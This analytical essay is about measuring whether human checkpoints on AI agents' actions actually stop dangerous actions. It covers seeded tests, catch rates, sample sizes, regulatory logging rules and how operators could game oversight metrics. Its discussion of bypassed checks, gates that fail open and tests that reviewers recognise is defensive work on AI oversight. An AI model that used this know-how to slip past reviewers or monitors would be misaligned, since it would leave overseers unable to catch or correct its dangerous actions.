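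Both systems could also have looked safe before they failed. If nothing went wrong at Guam in the 29 months or so before the crash, that record would still have been compatible with a crash about every ten months. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and none of the company's 37 recorded crashes and incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. That record was compatible with hitting one pedestrian in every 17,000 trips on the route, or one about every 17 days for a fleet making 1,000 trips a day.

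Counting harm before and after a change is more informative when the harm is common enough. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives* describes a program that cut the number of low-risk patients on heart monitors by 15.5%. The hospital recorded 126 cardiopulmonary arrests in the 13 months before the program began and 122 afterwards. If the two periods were equally long and had similar patients, these counts are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 24% rise. Monitoring is also meant to get help to patients quickly, so deaths could rise even if the number of arrests stayed the same.

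### Counting the cancers that screening missed

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided many of these problems with a large control group and a long follow-up. It reduced human reading rather than alarms, but this carried the same risk of missing something. Ordinarily, two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

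In the AI group, a model gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The model also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the program dropped the second reading only for women whose scores suggested they didn't need it.

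Earlier results for AI-supported mammography showed a 44% fall in reading workload and a 29% rise in cancers detected (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026), but they didn't show whether it missed more of the cancers that matter. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

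There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but a rough 95% range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers called AI-supported screening "noninferior", meaning they could rule out an increase larger than a margin chosen in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, which these numbers don't establish.

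The gain in detection also needs careful interpretation. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, screening caught 73.8% of cancers in the control group (its sensitivity). Together with the 93 interval cancers, that implies that double reading found about 262. A 29% increase would bring the AI group to about 338, or 76 more, yet only about 11 fewer cancers appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would probably have become apparent only after more than two years, or never. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better measure of dangerous misses than the number of cancers detected. False alarms didn't rise, as screening wrongly flagged 1.5% of women without cancer in both groups (a specificity of 98.5%).

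The trial had to be very large because interval cancers are rare. With 1,000 women in each group, the researchers would have expected about two per group, too few to tell a safe change from one that doubled the number of missed cancers.

### How the reductions differed

| | Did anyone examine the suppressed cases by type? | What took over? | Did anyone count misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | No documented reasons; a 54-mile radius applied to all alerts | Controllers' and pilots' ordinary checks | No; two evaluations led to no correction |
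| Tempe | One rule covered every emergency that needed hard braking | One operator, with no alert when the delay began | NTSB describes no count of real emergencies delayed |
| Boston | Yes, using alarm data and staff responses | Fewer but more urgent alarms | Staff attributed no harm to the changes |
| MASAI | A model scored each mammogram | One radiologist, with a second for higher scores | Yes, for two years and against a control group |

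Examining alarms by type matters because a mostly false group may contain one kind that is often real. At Guam, the FAA could have looked for the places or flight paths that produced the most false alerts and changed the settings there. Its adjustments after the crash suggest this was feasible. Uber's rule was also badly targeted, because it delayed braking only when the software judged that gentle braking wouldn't be enough, so any real hazard left especially little time.

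A replacement safeguard helps only if it works when the first one fails. The radiologists in MASAI had a mammogram in front of them and a defined task, whereas Uber's operator had to notice a rare failure after many uneventful trips. The NTSB points out that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when it fails less often, so improving Uber's software could have made its operator less likely to notice the remaining failures.

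Four cases can't establish that these differences caused the outcomes. The failures are well documented because people died and the NTSB investigated, whereas many equally careless reductions may have caused no harm that anyone noticed. The evidence for Boston is also much weaker than for MASAI. Boston's method was sensible, but a clean six-week record can't show that the new settings were as safe as the old ones.

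### A study that would settle it

An operator can begin by checking what a reduction would remove. The imaginary company's detector flags 1,009 actions a day, of which 9 are dangerous. If the company wants to stop sending 900 of these flags to reviewers, it could first have careful reviewers judge all 900 each day for a while, with enough time and information to be confident in their answers.

If reviewers found no dangers in 3,000 flags, the bound would be 1 in 1,000. The company could then still miss up to 0.9 dangers a day, a tenth of the dangers its detector flags. If they found none in 30,000 flags, the bound would fall to about one missed danger every 11 days. Reviewing 30,000 flags at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours over 33 days, which is what the company already spends on them. It would therefore only have to delay the reduction by about a month to check these flags first.

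The company should do this for each type of flag, since a clean result for file edits isn't evidence that database commands are safe. Counting won't work for rare types, because a flag that appears once a week would take 58 years to reach 3,000 cases. The company should keep such a flag unless it has another reason to think the action is safe, such as that the action can affect only a disposable copy of the data.

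This check can't show whether reviewers catch more of the remaining dangers when they have fewer requests to read, which is the main benefit critics of heavy escalation expect. The check also depends on reviewers recognizing danger. To measure the overall effect, the company would have to randomly assign teams to the old or new detector settings and count all the harm in both groups, including harm from actions the detector never flagged. The people judging the harm shouldn't know which settings each team used.

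The company would also have to decide in advance how large an increase in harm it must rule out. The table shows how many harmful events a trial would need, across two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of ruling out that increase if the new settings are as safe as the old ones.

| Increase to rule out | Harmful events needed | Duration at 5 events a day | Duration at 1 event a month |
|---|---|---|---|
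| 20% | about 943 | 6 months | 79 years |
| 50% | about 191 | 5 weeks | 16 years |
| 100% | about 65 | 2 weeks | 5 years |

The trial is practical for common mistakes but not for disasters. A company that loses a database once a year would have to count something more frequent, such as deleted files that someone had to restore, as MASAI counted interval cancers instead of deaths. The substitute is useful only if both kinds of harm come from the same mistakes. If the new settings halved accidental deletions but let through an occasional password leak, counting deletions would make the new settings look safer than the old ones.

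## Can operators tell whether human review still works?

A trial that counts harm can take months, but an operator needs to know sooner if its reviewers have stopped catching dangers. Approval logs give some clues every day. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long each decision takes, how often the system escalates, how often reviewers override it and how many planted errors they catch. They also recommend capping each reviewer's load separately for each risk level, because ten database deletions may need more thought than a hundred file edits.

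The table adds precision, bypass and agreement between reviewers to their list. In a seeded test, the operator plants a known danger among real cases.

| Measure | Formula | What it reveals | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per reviewer-hour | requests ÷ hours reviewers worked | Whether the load exceeds capacity | An average hides bursts and counts hard and easy requests alike |
| Precision | flags on real dangers ÷ all flags | How much review time goes to false alarms | Someone must know which flags were real, and dangers the detector missed don't count |
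| Queue age | time now − time the oldest open request arrived | Whether reviewers are falling behind | It also stays low if reviewers approve without reading |
| Time per decision | time of answer − time the reviewer opened the request | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A slow answer may come from someone who went to lunch |
| Override rate | requests refused or changed ÷ requests answered | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the agent | It depends on how many requests deserve refusal |
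| Bypass rate | actions that skipped the check ÷ actions that should have had it | How much work the system covers | The skipped actions may be more dangerous than the rest |
| Agreement between reviewers | (observed − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Whether reviewers apply the same standard | Reviewers may all make the same mistake |
| Catch rate on seeded tests | planted dangers stopped ÷ planted dangers shown | Whether reviewers stop dangers | The tests may be easier than real dangers |

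The override rate is especially easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers at the imaginary company each see a day's 1,009 flags and refuse ten. The first refuses all nine dangerous actions and one harmless action, while the second refuses ten harmless actions. Both have an override rate of 1%.

Precision can mislead in a more damaging way if the operator counts a flag as real only when a reviewer refuses it. Reviewers who stop 14% of dangers would refuse about one of the company's nine dangerous flags a day, so the detector's precision would appear to be 0.1% instead of 0.9%. A manager might then conclude that the detector is almost useless and cut the flags, when the problem is that reviewers miss most of the dangers.

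Operators need to correct agreement rates for chance because reviewers approve nearly everything. If two people each approve 97% of requests without looking at them, they will still agree about 94% of the time, which the formula converts to a score of zero.

Queue age is a weak measure of human review at a non-blocking gate. If requests expire after ten minutes, none in the queue is ever older than that, even if reviewers miss half of them. Operators should therefore count expired requests too. They should also check how many dangerous actions bypass the system, because a system that users bypass for only 10% of actions can still miss half of the dangerous ones.

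None of the eight measures shows how many dangers the detector misses. To find out, the operator can plant dangers among the agent's proposed actions before the detector sees them. Planting them directly in the review queue instead measures the reviewers' catch rate on its own.

### Which factor to improve first

Suppose two companies use non-blocking gates. The cautious company escalates on any doubt, so its detector flags nearly every danger, but many users have switched the check off and its reviewers are overloaded. The selective company escalates less, and more of its users and reviewers cooperate. As before, multiplying the four factors gives the share of dangerous actions that each company stops. The table also shows the effect of halving the failures at one stage, for example by raising coverage from 0.75 to 0.875.

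| Factor | Cautious | Total stopped if this stage's failures halve | Selective | Total stopped if this stage's failures halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.75 | 10.9% | 0.98 | 50.0% |
| Detector catch rate | 0.99 | 9.4% | 0.85 | 53.8% |
| Reviewed in time | 0.90 | 9.9% | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| Reviewer catch rate | 0.14 | 38.1% | 0.60 | 66.0% |
| **Total stopped with no change** | **9.4%** | | **49.5%** | |

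Both companies would gain most from better review. If they couldn't improve it, the cautious company should work on coverage next, and the selective company should work on its detector. But if the selective company raised its detector's catch rate by sending more requests to reviewers, a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 0.60 to about 0.55 would cancel the gain.

The cautious company could also make its gate blocking, so that no flagged action runs unreviewed. That would raise the total from 9.4% to 10.4% if nothing else changed. But if the longer waits led more users to switch the check off and coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.675, the total would return to about 9.4%.

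Most of the difference between the companies comes from the reviewers. If the selective company's reviewers had a catch rate of 14%, it would stop only 11.5% of dangerous actions, though it would still be slightly ahead because more of its users leave the system on. If both companies had coverage of 0.98 and reviewers with a catch rate of 60%, the cautious company would stop 52% of dangerous actions and the selective one 49%. In this example, escalating on any doubt is the better policy if it doesn't drive users away or make reviewers worse.

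All these numbers are invented, and a real operator would have the most trouble getting the reviewers' catch rate. If the selective company knew only the other three factors, it could conclude only that it stopped at most 82% of dangerous actions. The true figure could be 16% if the catch rate were 0.2, or 66% if it were 0.8.

Reid and colleagues suggest several ways to help reviewers, including software that searches and summarises agents' logs so a reviewer can quickly see what led to a request. They would also reserve some decisions for people, to keep up the skills that reviewing needs. Reviewers must have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access or roll back its work, so they can act on the dangers they notice.

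### Fictional guns in real luggage

Airports have mixed simulated threats with real cases for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described threat image projection (TIP), a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then introducing at checkpoints. TIP shows screeners fictional images of items such as guns at random throughout their shifts and records their responses.

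The X-ray machine stores images of real guns, knives and explosive devices. It occasionally merges one into the scan of a passenger's bag before the screener sees it. If the screener marks the bag as dangerous, the machine records a hit and displays a message that the item was fictional. If the screener clears the bag, the machine records a miss and notifies the screener. Neither result affects the passenger's bag.

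Real bombs almost never turn up, so without Threat Image Projection (TIP) a screener would get little feedback on whether they could spot one. TIP lets managers measure the catch rate during ordinary work, and researchers have used the records to study tiredness. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security work, describes a study of airport screeners in which the catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, then declined faster as the shift went on.

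That evidence, from people doing their real jobs, supports the idea that people get worse at checking a stream of mostly harmless cases. The early drop is much smaller than the one among Anthropic's testers, but the size of the decline may not transfer to command review, because screeners train to find a fairly short list of objects, while a dangerous command can take almost any form.

Operators of AI agents could copy the method by planting commands like those in the developer trial proposed earlier. They should also check that a refusal stops the action, perhaps by sending a harmless marked command through the same gate. Testing only the reviewer's judgment would miss a gate that fails open, like the one Jarmak's audit found.

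### When reviewers can recognise a test

TIP works only if the fictional items look real. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) points out that screeners shouldn't be able to find a fictional threat just by noticing flaws left when the images were merged. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that some of the images look artificial. They studied how these flaws affect detection in a simulated screening task, using images from an international airport.

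Even a moderate share of recognisable tests can badly inflate the score. Let *q* be the share of tests that reviewers recognise and always stop, and *r* their true catch rate on everything else. Then

measured catch rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Reviewers may recognise a planted command as a test because it names a folder that doesn't exist in the project, or because it uses a style that the agent never uses. If they catch 30% of real dangers but recognise half the tests and refuse all of those, they will score 65%. To check for this, the operator can write harmless decoys in the same way as the dangerous tests. If reviewers refuse the decoys much more often than ordinary harmless requests, they are probably reacting to how the tests look.

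Another problem with frequent tests is that they make danger seem more common. This may make reviewers more willing to refuse requests, as the image-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest. At the imaginary company, adding 50 tests a day would raise the share of requests that are dangerous from 0.9% to 5.6%.

This would be an advantage if the company kept the tests going, since reviewers would also be more willing to stop real dangers. Airports use TIP partly for this reason. The contractor QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater motivation, vigilance and familiarity with threats among TIP's benefits. But if the company tested its reviewers for only one week a year, the result would probably overstate how well they did the rest of the year.

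Seeded tests also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Reid and colleagues would therefore mix invented cases with replays of real near misses. For a replay, they would have people judge the case with plenty of time and resources, then see how many of the same problems reviewers catch under a normal workload. Replays can include dangers that no test writer would have invented, but the test would not count a problem as a miss if the careful judges also overlooked it.

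A single request may also look harmless when the danger lies in a chain of handoffs between agents. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in some finished tasks, why it happened, and where someone could have intervened. The operator would score the reviewers' accuracy and speed. A reviewer who can't explain a task with all the logs open probably didn't understand it when approving one of its steps.

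### How many tests an operator needs

To estimate a catch rate *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) / *d*²

tests. The number is largest when *r* is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 97 tests after rounding up. If the true rate were 14%, about 47 would be enough, but the operator doesn't know that in advance. A margin of 5 points would take 385.

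With 97 tests, the selective company could establish that its reviewers caught 50% to 70% of dangers, which would mean the whole system stopped about 41% to 58%. If it ran only ten tests and the reviewers caught six, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

At five tests a day, the imaginary company would need 20 working days to run 97 tests. The tests would add about 15 minutes of review a day and raise the share of dangerous requests only from 0.9% to 1.4%. At 50 tests a day, the company would finish in two days, but the tests would affect reviewers' expectations much more, as described above.

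The 97 tests give one figure for the whole team. Separate figures for each of six reviewers, or for each of six kinds of danger, would take 582 tests. One person's answers also tend to resemble each other, so 97 tests of a single reviewer reveal little about the rest of the team. Most operators should probably start with a figure for the team and test the most harmful kinds of action separately.

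### Must a checkpoint catch mistakes to be worth having?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight they require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it, and to track overrides afterwards.

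A weak check could do harm in the way Green describes. Suppose a company's checkpoint stops 14% of dangerous actions, and managers, reassured by it, give their agents access to more systems. If the wider access leads the agents to attempt over about 16% more dangerous actions, more of them get through than if the company had kept the old access and had no checkpoint.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database vendor MongoDB, writes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene. A customer refused a loan, for instance, may want a named person who can explain the decision and reverse it. Pan still expects a bank to be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls, partly because review is expensive. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70%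 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. On that figure, halving review would cut those costs by more than a third.

Green and Pan disagree less than it might seem. Pan defends checkpoints where people rarely intervene, which may be because little goes wrong, while Green objects to checkpoints where people miss errors. A reviewer who refuses nine of 1,009 flags rarely intervenes, but if those nine are the only real dangers, Green would have no reason to object.

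If a checkpoint catches few errors in seeded tests, recording who approved an action could still help an investigator, as with the named approvals in the AULA architecture described earlier. But it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing a danger that 86% of reviewers miss, and doing so would draw attention away from whoever set the reviewer's workload. A complete log and a named manager responsible for the agent's limits could provide much of the same accountability without a person approving each action.

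Requiring that oversight "works" also leaves open how well it must work. On the cost rule, a $5 review of the imaginary company's flags pays for itself if reviewers catch more than 0.6% of dangerous actions. The standard should be much higher if the company would not run the agents without human review. If it could tolerate only one of the ten harmful actions its agents attempt each day, its safety system would have to stop 90% of them, and neither of the two designs above comes close. Green's demand for evidence is most convincing in that situation, and about a hundred seeded tests is a modest request.

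### What regulators ask firms to record

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must keep an inventory of the AI they use, including its approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. They must also regularly review their controls, including human oversight, testing and monitoring, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

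Under the guidelines, firms should have the inventory and their governance in place by 7 October 2027, and the controls on AI in use, including human oversight, by 7 October 2028. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

MAS's November 2025 draft asked firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue when they design human oversight, and to document interventions and reviews, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. A firm that documented every intervention could calculate its override rate, but it would still need seeded tests to learn how many errors its reviewers missed.

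In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a separate framework that covers agents in more detail, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, and records the proposal, validation, decision and execution, as Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* explains. The checkpoint is usually software that applies the firm's rules, but the framework also sets out how to bring in a person.

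SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate either. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to expect questions about it in inspections, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore shaped what MAS later expected.

If a firm adds times and reviewers' names to a SAFR record, it can calculate the load, queue age, time per decision and override rate. It can't calculate a catch rate, because the record doesn't show which approved actions were dangerous. An action that skips the checkpoint leaves no entry there, so to measure bypass the firm would have to compare the checkpoint's records with logs from the systems that the agents act on.

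The EU AI Act also focuses on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each match. An investigator could use it to find the two people who confirmed a false match, but not to learn how many false matches they usually let through. Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these requirements don't yet apply to high-risk systems.

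International guidance for banks has so far focused on when AI agents must get human approval. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, recommends clear, risk-based triggers for this, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. A bank could adopt sensible triggers and still send every request to a reviewer who approves it without reading it.

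### How operators could game the measures

An operator that must report these figures to a regulator or customer has a reason to make them look good. It may not need to lie, because each measure can improve while protection gets worse.

| Measure | How to improve it without improving protection | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per reviewer-hour | Bundle many actions into one request, or count managers as reviewers | Actions per request, and hours actually spent reviewing |
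| Precision | Flag only the most obvious dangers | The detector's catch rate on planted dangers |
| Queue age | Approve in bulk, or let requests expire sooner | Expired requests and time per decision |
| Time per decision | Disable the "approve" button for ten seconds | Catch rate before and after the change |
| Override rate | Give reviewers a quota of refusals | Share of refused actions that were harmless |
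| Bypass rate | Reclassify exceptions as approved policy | Share of all actions that ran without a check |
| Agreement between reviewers | Show the second reviewer the first one's answer | Agreement when they answer separately |
| Catch rate on seeded tests | Use easy tests, or run them when the queue is short | Tests written and timed by an outsider |

Changing the detector to improve precision could do the most damage. If the imaginary company flagged only one action a day, and that action was always dangerous, the detector's precision would rise from 0.9% to 100%, but its catch rate would fall from 90% to 10%. Publishing both rates would make the change obvious.

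For outsiders to compare two systems, each operator would have to publish at least the following for every level of risk:

- the number of actions its agents took, and the share that ran without a check
- the share of planted dangers that its detector flagged
- the share of requests that reviewers answered in time, including during the busiest hour
- the shares of planted dangers and of harmless requests that reviewers refused
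- the number of tests behind each catch rate, and who wrote them
- the number of harmful actions it later discovered, and how many of them a reviewer had approved

Few of these figures would reveal trade secrets, although an attacker might benefit from knowing which kinds of danger reviewers miss most often. An operator could give that breakdown to a regulator and publish only the totals.

Catch rates would still be hard to compare if every company wrote its own tests. A 60% catch rate on subtle attacks may be better than 90% on commands that obviously delete everything. British airports partly avoid this problem because the UK regulates the use of TIP for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ manages the set of test items. An outside body could do the same for AI agents by maintaining a common set of dangerous requests and adapting it to each company's systems.

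The body would need more tests than a company needs for its own use. If one company scored 60% and another 50%, each on 97 tests, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the second company might really be better. The body would need about 390 tests at each company to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. It would also have to keep the tests secret and replace them often, or companies could train their detectors and reviewers to recognise the test requests.
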